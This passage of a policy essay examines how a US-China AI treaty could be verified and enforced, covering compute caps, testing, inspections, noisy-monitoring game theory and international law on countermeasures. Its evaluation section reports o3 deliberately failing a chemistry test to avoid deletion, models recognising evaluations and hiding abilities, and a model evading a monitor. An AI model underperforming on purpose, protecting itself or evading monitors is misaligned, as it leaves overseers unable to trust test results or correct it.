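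False or worthless results are much harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties: confirming that the developer submitted the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and making the test effective. A secure area on the chip could help with the first two. It would run only code that both sides had approved, and it could confirm that the tested model had the same weights as the one customers later used. But existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined state, and secure hardware can't make a badly designed test effective. Developers who know the questions in advance can train the model to answer them, so Harack and colleagues recommend making the testing infrastructure open but keeping the test content secret.

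Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei has offered to admit to Anthropic, would address part of the problem. They could watch developers prepare a test, compare the tested model with the released one, and follow it for months. Outside testers can rarely do this much. O'Brien finds in *Evaluation Awareness* that independent evaluators, including the US government's testing centre, lack the time and access for rigorous work. But evaluators inside an American company would reassure the Chinese government only if it believed their reports. For a treaty, some evaluators would have to come from China or from a body that both governments trust, and Chinese developers would have to admit similar teams.

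A newer problem, even for a good evaluator, is that models often recognise a test. According to O'Brien, a model that does so may underperform to hide a dangerous ability, or behave better than it would in real use. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note that the developers would delete high-scoring models. It worked out the correct answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

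Newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Evaluators can sometimes detect this by reading a model's written reasoning, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing any. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

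Test awareness does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot correct for it.

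A country can appear to break a treaty without being at fault, because a model may hide an ability during testing. Suppose that China submits clean test results for a model, and three months after its release American researchers find that it can help make a biological weapon. Chinese officials may have falsified the results, allowed a sloppy test, or run a proper test on a model that hid its ability. Only the first two would break the promise, but the Americans could have the same evidence in all three cases.

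### Deployment: public release and internal use

Governments would notice a forbidden public release of a model within hours. They would still have to test whether the model crossed the agreed line and find out whether the other government had allowed the release or a thief had leaked the weights.

Internal use leaves few outward signs. A developer can run a powerful model on its own computers for months without announcing it, and could use it to build the next model. This is true in open societies too. The AI Security Institute's December results show how well a model code-named DERWENT evaded a monitor in a simulated test, but, as 凤凰网科技 notes, the institute did not disclose whose model it was.

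Some proposals would cover internal use anyway. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives, as one example rule, a requirement that AI systems be approved before any deployment, even inside the company. It also predicts that what the United States and China negotiate will depend largely on what they can verify. One way to check such a rule would be to prove that the model running on a given set of chips is one that has passed its tests. Amodo lists this among the claims its tools might eventually support. Another way, from Scher and Thiergart, is to keep the weights inside a particular data centre and watch it closely. Both methods work only if the verifier knows about every copy of the model.

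Military use is even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and say it would be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. By that assessment, the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen is among the hardest promises for the two governments to check.

### Inspectors now or instruments later

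Most of the technical surveys call for years of preparation. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, such as rapid algorithmic progress and training that developers can easily spread over many sites. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology on or around the chips, and a state could probably circumvent these until researchers have done much more work. The other three (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) could begin with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years.

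That work has begun on a small scale. Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has an interest in its success, is piloting a system that re-runs jobs on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and the team publishes its findings, including negative ones. Neither project is close to monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips.

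*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that nobody needs to wait to begin a slowdown. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read (but not change) company messages, code, work logs and records of what the chips are doing. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could check the jobs that use the most computing for forbidden research and use AI systems to search the rest.

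Inspectors could check promises that can't be verified by counting chips. They could see how long AI agents work without supervision, how much computing a company devotes to internal use, and which abilities it is training into a finished model. An evaluator from the other country might also catch a developer submitting a weaker model for testing.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist, and Choussat and Khoja want governments to use the time gained through inspections to develop better instruments. They differ mostly on how much access a government would ever grant. The surveys look for methods that a suspicious state could accept, while Choussat and Khoja assume a political shock severe enough to make it accept far more.

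Choussat and Khoja are confident that inspectors could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for a known company, but nobody has tried it against a state determined to cheat. They suggest that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents to search its records, which would mean trusting tools that the inspected side controls. Inspectors would also be unable to reach hidden projects. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip producers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find these, so their approach has the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

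In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, researchers from both countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Human inspection fits most naturally under the first, cryptographic evidence under the second, and checks on chips and data centres under the third. The researchers start by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further research and testing. They also want the two countries to develop verification tools in a way both can trust. A tool that only American engineers had examined would do little to reassure Chinese officials, however well it worked.

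### What inspection gives away

A government that intends to comply with an agreement may still refuse inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's account of their argument, each state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating and still be safe for the state being inspected. For some weapons no such level exists, so two states arm even though both would prefer restraint.

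The United States and the Soviet Union ran into this problem in 1963, when they discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Inspections could provide reassurance, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspection most.

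Some technologies make the dilemma worse. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn commercial secrets. AI data centres fall in between because they are large and visible, but the same chips can serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking only that a training run stayed under the cap might also learn how quickly China could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which buildings supported its military.

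AI also makes small disclosures more revealing. Analysts could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to work out a laboratory's development schedule. Daley describes a resulting loop in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

Privacy-preserving computation is meant to break this loop. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that it used the right program and data, while the other party sees only the result. An American verifier could then learn that a Chinese run had stayed under the cap without learning anything about the model. Daley would add rules that let the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced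 information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could do this for a whole regime against a hostile state. No protocol can stop intelligence agencies from combining the result with what they know from other sources.

Choussat and Khoja answer that inspectors would add little to the loss of AI companies' secrets, which already leak through staff who change jobs, bribery and cyberattack. This is a fair reply about theft as long as security stays poor, but it weakens if companies start guarding their models like military secrets. It also doesn't address the risk that inspections would help a rival plan an attack. Choussat and Khoja themselves suggest that if a country refused inspection, its rival could slow it down by sabotaging suppliers or corrupting training runs. If the country had previously admitted inspectors, its rival would have a much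 better idea of what to target.

### Whether breaches would show more easily in America

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see a further imbalance. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and to the Cold War, when, in their view, American institutions kept the United States from cheating but it had to rely on a deceptive Soviet Union. Journalists, courts and employees would also be more likely to expose an American breach, so reciprocity would punish American violations and miss Chinese ones.

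They argue that China would cheat and that the United States would be unable to prove it. Inspectors cannot settle the first claim, because it concerns intentions. Whether the second is true depends on the kind of commitment. The United States is at only a small disadvantage in monitoring large data centres, because satellites can photograph western China as easily as Texas, and most of the firms that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are outside China. Its disadvantage is much greater for evaluations and internal use, where the evidence comes from people and company records. Whistleblower programmes would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who reported a state-backed project to foreigners would be taking an enormous risk.

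Treaty inspections are meant to reduce this imbalance, and China has accepted some before. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, carries out treaty-based inspections in China's civil nuclear sector alongside Chinese regulators. This shows that foreign inspectors can work within the Chinese system, but the inspections cover only civil plants, not the weapons programme, and civil and military AI may share the same buildings.

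Some Chinese experts want evidence that outsiders can check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong calls for rigorous testing of dangerous capabilities before release and for tamper-evident records of what models do, so that nobody has to take a developer's word. Shih and colleagues' paper has Chinese co-authors. Neither publication commits the Chinese government to anything, but both are some evidence that verification is not only an American demand.

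Under Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, the imbalance in openness could also affect the bargaining. The United States already reveals a lot through its press, courts and company filings, so it would give up less secrecy than China by admitting inspectors. Chinese officials might therefore want something in return, such as easier access to chips. They also have reason to be suspicious, because the United States keeps some of its computing classified.

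### How soon each breach would show

Nobody has measured how long it would take to detect a breach of an AI agreement, so the times below are rough estimates based on the methods above. Each is the time until the first solid evidence appears. Officials would need more time to decide whether that evidence was enough to act on.

| Commitment and breach | Observable sign | Likely detection time | Suitability for retaliation |
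|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute:** oversized run at a declared site | Job logs that do not account for the chips' working hours | Days to weeks with continuous monitoring, up to a year with annual audits | Good, because the run may still be under way and the other side can lift its own cap |
| **Compute:** training at a hidden site | Missing chips, unexplained power use, unusual cooling equipment, an informant | Months to years, perhaps never for a small site | Uncertain, because the model may be finished first |
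| **Evaluation:** missing results | Nothing arrives by the deadline | The same day | Good for small penalties in another field, but suspending one's own tests would be self-defeating |
| **Evaluation:** false or worthless results | A dangerous ability appears after release, or an insider reports the fraud | Months, perhaps never | Poor, because an honest test can also give a wrong result |
| **Deployment:** forbidden public release | Anyone can use or download the model | Hours to days, plus time for testing | Clear evidence, but a penalty can only deter the next release |
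| **Deployment:** forbidden internal use | Company records, or computing that the declared work does not explain | Days to weeks with inspectors inside the company, otherwise perhaps never | Poor without inspectors |

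## Deciding that a breach has happened

Before a government can act on a sign of a breach, its officials have to reach a finding, a conclusion that a breach has occurred. Suppose that American analysts review each declared data centre in China once a month, comparing its power use with its job logs. If the site is breaking the cap, the review raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time. If the site is complying, the review still raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Suppose too that 5 per cent of reviews involve a real breach. (These figures are illustrative, like the payoffs in the earlier table.)

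Out of 1,000 reviews, 50 involve a breach, and 45 of those raise an alarm. About 48 of the 950 reviews without a breach also raise an alarm. A single alarm therefore means a breach only about 49 per cent of the time. If the United States retaliated after every alarm, about half of its retaliation would punish China for a breach it had not committed.

A second alarm raises the probability of a breach to about 94 per cent if it is independent of the first. Satellite images of the cooling equipment could provide an independent check, unlike a second reading from the same faulty electricity meter. With monthly reviews, a site that complied all year would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If officials acted only when two independent checks agreed, that chance would fall to 3 per cent, but they would catch 81 per cent of breaches instead of 90.

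The probability that an alarm indicates a breach also depends on how common officials thought breaches were beforehand. After a single alarm, an American official who thinks a fifth of reviews involve a breach should put the probability at 82 per cent, while one who thinks only one review in a hundred does should put it at 15 per cent. Two governments can therefore honestly disagree about the same alarm.

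### How one mistake echoes

Suppose both governments play tit-for-tat and respect the cap, but American officials act on a false alarm and exceed it for one period. Chinese officials see a breach and exceed the cap in the next period, by which time the Americans have returned to it. The Americans then answer the Chinese breach, and so on. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) describes this cycle, in which the players alternate between the best payoff and the worst. With the payoffs used here, each government averages 1.9 per period instead of 2.5. The way governments respond to each other is closer to taking turns than to moving simultaneously. Neill shows that when players take turns, one error leads to unbroken mutual defection, which is worth only 1.0 per period.

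A later mistake can end the cycle or turn it into a full race. If officials are as likely to mistake a breach for compliance as the reverse, two governments playing tit-for-tat end up respecting the cap only half the time. This holds however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes only delay the result.

With the monitor in the example, the governments would respect the cap two-thirds of the time, because the monitor misses a tenth of breaches and each miss can end the cycle of retaliation. If it caught every breach but still raised false alarms, both governments would eventually end up in a permanent race. Better detection can therefore make tit-for-tat worse unless the governments also forgive some apparent breaches.

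One forgiving strategy, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two breaches in a row. But a rival that knows this can breach every other period and average 2.85. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so the rival cannot plan around it, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains. A government can forgive a breach with a probability of up to

min[1−(T−C)/(C−S), (C−R)/(T−R)]

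before cheating starts to pay. The expression on the left stops a rival from breaching once and then returning to the cap, and the one on the right stops it from breaching all the time. They come to about 0.63 and 0.68, so the limit is 0.63.

That limit assumes that governments see every breach and value the future as much as the present. With the imperfect monitor and δ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.52. If both governments retaliated after only half of all alarms, chosen at random, they would respect the cap about 96 per cent of the time, compared with two-thirds under ordinary tit-for-tat. Officials are unlikely to decide at random how to treat a violation, but they could get a similar effect by responding to some alarms with only a question.

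In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even faster. A contrite government that has breached by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. This would help if an American developer had exceeded the cap without its government's knowledge. It helps much less after a false alarm, because the accused government has no breach to be contrite about. Neither approach is safe when a single breach could win the race.

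### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, models a cartel whose members promise to limit production but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. In the model's equilibrium, all the firms start a price war when the price drops below an agreed trigger, and they return to the agreement after a fixed time.

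The threat of a price war deters the firms from cheating, so weak demand causes every price war that occurs. The firms know this and still have to fight each one, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices as bad luck.

Suppose the two AI powers share one monitor with the error rates above and agree to race for a fixed time after any alarm. At δ = 0.9, one period of racing is enough to deter a breach, and false alarms reduce the agreement's value to each side from 25 to about 24.4. A permanent race after the first alarm would also deter breaches, but it would reduce that value to about 20.3, because a false alarm would eventually end the agreement. If the monitor caught only half of all breaches, deterrence would require two periods of racing.

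A politician would struggle to defend retaliation against a country that had probably complied. Negotiators could make a response easier to defend by not requiring an accusation. For example, a treaty could automatically suspend its cap for both sides for a month after an unexplained power reading. However, a nervous government might not accept a month without the cap.

### Waiting for the evidence to add up

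*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies a strategy that holds back punishment until there is enough statistical evidence of a breach. The players agree on how often each will take each action. They can see what the others did, but not whether the others were following the agreed frequencies. Each player therefore gets a running score, which tends to grow if the player's record departs from the agreed pattern. When any score crosses a threshold, everyone switches permanently to punishment.

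With two players and a tolerated 5 per cent risk of wrongful punishment, the threshold is 40. That 5 per cent covers the whole game, however long it lasts, whereas the 5 per cent false alarm rate in the monthly reviews applies to each review. If the players are patient enough, this strategy can sustain almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

In a simplified version of the score for the monitor above, each alarm multiplies the score by 18, because an alarm is 18 times as likely after a breach as after compliance. Each clean review divides it by 9.5. If the score starts at 1, two alarms in a row are enough to bring it to 40, but one is not.

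Clean reviews offset later alarms. After five clean reviews, it would take six alarms in a row to trigger punishment, so a government could comply for a while and then cheat with little risk. Capitaine and colleagues recognise this weakness, and can guarantee prompt detection only of violators that cheat at a steady rate. Their other version uses only the results from the current batch of periods. It can deter any pattern of cheating, but the risk of wrongful punishment returns with each batch, and a violator can still cheat early in a batch and enjoy the gain until the batch ends.

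Waiting also weakens deterrence, as in the earlier calculation with a delay of n periods. The delay depends mostly on the size of the breach and is longer for small ones. In the paper's upper limit on the expected wait, halving the size of a breach multiplies one term by 4 and the other by 32. Making the test more cautious has a smaller effect, since cutting the tolerated risk of wrongful punishment from 5 to 0.5 per cent less than doubles the term it affects.

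Under an AI agreement, a finding of breach must come within the response window, the period when a response can still undo the violator's advantage. Suppose the window is six months. If the first alarm comes after two months, the second comes a month later, and officials in Washington then argue for two months, they have one month left to respond.

### How sure is sure enough

A government should retaliate if the expected benefit of answering a real breach is greater than the expected harm of answering an imaginary one. This means that the probability of a breach has to exceed

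harm / (harm + benefit).

If wrongful retaliation would do three times as much harm as justified retaliation would do good, officials should be more than 75 per cent sure of a breach before retaliating. Being 10 per cent sure might be enough to request an extra inspection, since a mistake there would do little harm. In the example, one alarm would therefore justify asking questions but probably not lifting the cap, and two would justify a much stronger response.

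The same formula lowers the standard of proof when missing a breach would be disastrous. If American officials feared that a hidden project was about to give China a decisive lead, they might want to act on a 20 per cent probability. They would be wrong four times out of five, and their response might be severe enough to start the race they feared.

International courts have usually asked for more certainty. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain sued Albania after mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in 1946. Because a state cannot easily collect evidence on another's territory, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, but only if that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. The United States failed to meet the court's standard in a later case about its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. One attack followed a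 mine explosion that damaged an American warship. In 2003 the court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

A treaty could set different standards of proof for different responses. It might let a party demand an inspection on reasonable suspicion, suspend its own cap if a breach was more likely than not, and impose penalties in other fields only on clear and convincing evidence. These standards come from domestic law and do not correspond to exact probabilities, but officials would at least have to say how sure they were before choosing a response.

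### Who makes the finding

Negotiators would also have to decide whose judgement counts. The periods below are rough estimates:

| Who decides | Speed | Secrecy of sources | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each state, from its own intelligence** | Days to weeks | Sources can stay secret | Low outside its allies, because the state is judging its own case |
| **A joint commission of both governments** | Weeks to months, or never if it needs consensus | Each side chooses what to show the other | High if both agree, but the accused can block agreement |
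| **A technical body with its own inspectors** | Weeks to months if it has access, otherwise years | States can keep their sources if inspectors find their own evidence | High on the facts, lower on whether they amount to a breach |
| **An arbitral panel** | Months to years | The accused normally sees the evidence against it | High with other countries, though the loser may reject the ruling |

Intelligence agencies will reach their own conclusions about a breach whatever the treaty says, and a government that feels in danger will not wait long for anyone else's. But that government may have trouble convincing others. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intelligence to the UN Security Council to show that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Other countries then had good reason to ask for more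 than American assurances.

Publishing the evidence might convince them, but it can also expose the source. If an engineer had told the CIA about a secret training run, proof of the run could lead Chinese security officers to the engineer. A technical body could partly solve this problem. American officials could tell its inspectors where to look, and the inspectors could collect evidence they were free to publish, but only if China let them in.

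A technical body can be slow as well. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Inspectors visited the site within months, but the governments on the board also had to agree on whether the facts amounted to non-compliance. Arbitration takes about as long, with the South China Sea tribunal needing three and a half years.

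Arms control has long used joint commissions of the two governments, and trade has long used panels. For AI, national governments, a joint commission, inspectors and a panel could act in sequence. Each government could take small, reversible steps based on its own intelligence while the commission asked for an explanation. Inspectors would then report on the facts within a fixed time, such as thirty days. A panel could later rule on whether the response had been justified, and award compensation if it had not. The risk of having to pay might make officials more careful about acting on weak evidence, without forcing them to wait while a training run finished.

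### When a company breaks the promise

Governments sign treaties, but companies train most frontier models. If inspectors proved that a Chinese developer had exceeded the cap, they would still have to show that China had breached the treaty.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts under the state's instructions, direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Neither state ownership nor the state's knowledge of the conduct is enough by itself.

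But a state can be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case, the court never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. An AI treaty could create a similar duty. Under the illustrative clause from the beginning, neither party may "permit" an oversized run by its companies. The American government would only have to show that the Chinese government had allowed one, though Chinese officials could still reply that they had not known about it.

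A stricter clause would make each government responsible for the result, whatever it knew. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes close by making states responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Strict responsibility would remove the dispute over what a government knew, but it would expose the United States to retaliation if a start-up in Texas broke the rules without its knowledge.

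A notice rule would be a compromise. The American government would tell China which company it suspected and why, and China would have perhaps thirty days to investigate and stop any forbidden work. If the work continued, China could no longer claim not to know about it, and its inaction would be the breach. But the company could use those thirty days to finish its run, move its chips or delete its records, so the treaty might require it to pause the disputed work as soon as the notice arrived.

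### A quarrel over the facts and the rule

A dispute between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 raised most of these problems. It concerned distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each said they were victims of distillation attacks. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese labs. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. The evidence of a campaign lay mainly in patterns across accounts, and only Anthropic held the full records.

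The White House repeated the accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

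On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of targeting American AI models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes an unusually specific advisory. For most of the companies, it listed the American models they had targeted. It also described how operators disguised their requests, for example through fake accounts and resellers that hid where the traffic came from. The agencies were much more cautious about the role of the Chinese state. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but not that the government directed them.

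Under the general rules of state responsibility, the companies' conduct would not be attributable to China merely because China knew about it. That knowledge would matter only if China had a duty to stop them, and no AI agreement between China and the United States creates one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, and the government documents among them also don't show that the conduct was attributable to China, because they encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distil American models.

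A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also called distillation a common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears. The Chinese government thus disputed the American account of the facts and also denied that the conduct would break any rule.

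The rule was unclear. CyberScoop described the American charge as "illegally" distilling models, while the Reuters investigation said distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, but those terms are contracts with customers and do not bind China. A narrower rule might have a better chance. If the two governments agreed to act against companies that use fraudulent accounts to collect answers from another company's models, China could keep defending distillation as a technique, and investigators would have something definite to prove.

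They would still have to settle how much harm the practice had done in order to decide the size of any response. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The published figures cannot resolve this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's numbers cover campaigns against Claude and do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The lists of suspects also differed, since Anthropic named seven labs and the agencies named six.

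American companies did not need to wait for an agreed finding. The advisory suggested that they secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers who were wrongly flagged would get worse answers without knowing it. Such customers could easily outnumber the distillers. If one account in a thousand belonged to a distiller, and a filter caught 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest, about eleven out of twelve flagged accounts would be innocent.

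By late November, safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company can generally refuse or limit its service without proving that anyone broke a treaty. Governments have a similar option in retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that needs no prior breach to justify it. But the other side may still retaliate, even when no finding of breach is needed. In September the Chinese commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. If both governments carried out their threats, each would say it was responding to the other, the United States to theft and China to unprovoked suppression.

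## How arms control treaties have answered breaches

In international law, a countermeasure is a response that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken a rule first. Suppose the United States and China have signed a cap on training runs, and American officials find that China has exceeded it. Letting American developers exceed the cap in response would ordinarily violate the treaty. Article 22 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses this, but only if the response meets the conditions for a countermeasure. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed anything.

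### The conditions for a countermeasure

Articles 49 to 54 set out the conditions for countermeasures, which the International Law Commission (2001) explained in a commentary on a late draft. A countermeasure has to respond to a real breach. A state that relies on its own judgement that a breach has occurred acts at its own risk, and may itself be in breach if it is wrong. In the earlier example of monthly reviews, a government that lifted its cap after every alarm would break the treaty about as often as it responded to a real breach.

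Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice if it must act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets before their owner can move them. A government that thought a forbidden training run was weeks from completion would probably rely on this exception. Countermeasures must stop if the breach has stopped and a court or tribunal that can bind both sides has taken up the dispute, unless the accused state isn't cooperating with the court in good faith.

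The response must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake. It doesn't have to concern the obligation that was breached. The Commission rejected that restriction partly because the injured state may have nothing equivalent to withhold, and partly because copying some breaches, such as human rights violations, would achieve nothing. Skipping tests for biological risk because another state skipped them would also achieve nothing. Still, a response in the same field is more likely to count as proportionate.

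A countermeasure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, so it is temporary. The injured state must, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume its own obligations later, and must end it once the violator has complied and made good the damage. The permanent race in a grim trigger strategy would fail this test if the violator returned to the cap. Some countermeasures cannot be fully reversed, however. The Commission points out that notice of an activity is worthless once the activity has taken place. If China withheld test results until after a model's release, American officials would lose their thirty days to prepare, even if China then sent the results.

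Some responses are unlawful however serious the breach. A countermeasure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, so a state may not answer a breach by striking a data centre. It also may not harm the other state's diplomats or ignore a procedure for settling the dispute. Negotiators can replace most of the other rules on countermeasures with their own, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they agreed to seek authorisation before retaliating.

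### Suspending the treaty itself

A government can also suspend the treaty. Suspension lifts the cap, whereas a countermeasure leaves the cap in force and excuses one side for exceeding it. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows a party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it, wholly or partly, if the other party commits a material breach. A breach is material if the violator repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A run far above the cap would almost certainly qualify, but a test report that arrived a week late probably would not.

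Article 60 does not require a response to be proportionate, but the procedure for using it is slow. A party must announce what it intends to do and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If the other side objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. In the earlier example of a six-month response window, officials had only one month left once they agreed on a finding, which is too short for a three-month wait, so an AI treaty would need its own shorter deadlines. A party can also lose the right to suspend if it knows about a breach but acts as if it accepts that the treaty remains in force. A government that forgives some breaches to avoid a cycle of retaliation would therefore be wise to state in writing that it reserves its rights.

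China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States has never ratified it, but American officials have used its definition of a material breach when deciding how to respond to violations.

### A quarrel over an airliner

A leading ruling on proportionality concerns Pan American World Airways. In 1978 the airline began flying from the American West Coast to Paris, with passengers changing to a smaller aircraft in London. France said its air agreement with the United States did not allow the change of aircraft. On 3 May, French police surrounded the plane at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London without letting anyone off.

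The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On 31 May, its aviation regulator ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July. The order never took effect, because on 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that let Pan Am make a limited number of flights in the meantime. The tribunal found in *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (Reports of International Arbitral Awards, 1978) that Pan Am could change aircraft in London and that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did.

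France argued that the American response was out of proportion. The tribunal weighed the principle at stake as well as the two sides' financial losses, because the United States had based its aviation policy on agreements with many other countries. On that basis, it found that the response was not "clearly disproportionate", though the arbitrators admitted they could judge this only very roughly. One of them, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the response was proportionate.

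In a later case, Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube. The International Court of Justice ruled that the diversion was a disproportionate countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

Under these rulings, American officials could argue that even a small Chinese overrun threatened the principle of the cap and justified a strong response, and Chinese officials could argue the same about an American one. The arbitrators in the airline case foresaw the danger of escalation. They called countermeasures a bet that the other side would be wise, not that it would be weak, and wrote that a genuine effort to resolve the dispute should accompany them. The bet succeeded within ten weeks, but the two governments were allies and could restart a cancelled flight at any time.

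### Responses that need no excuse

Many responses to an AI breach would not have to meet these conditions, because they would be retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation. The International Law Commission's examples include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the end of voluntary aid. No agreement obliges the United States to share safety research with Chinese laboratories or to continue the AI dialogue, so it could stop either without proving a breach. It could also refuse to license a chip sale, unless a trade agreement limited its right to do so. But it would need a legal justification to turn away inspectors whom a treaty entitled to enter.

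Retorsion is convenient, but a government that can restrict chip sales for any reason may struggle to convince the other side that complying will end the restriction.

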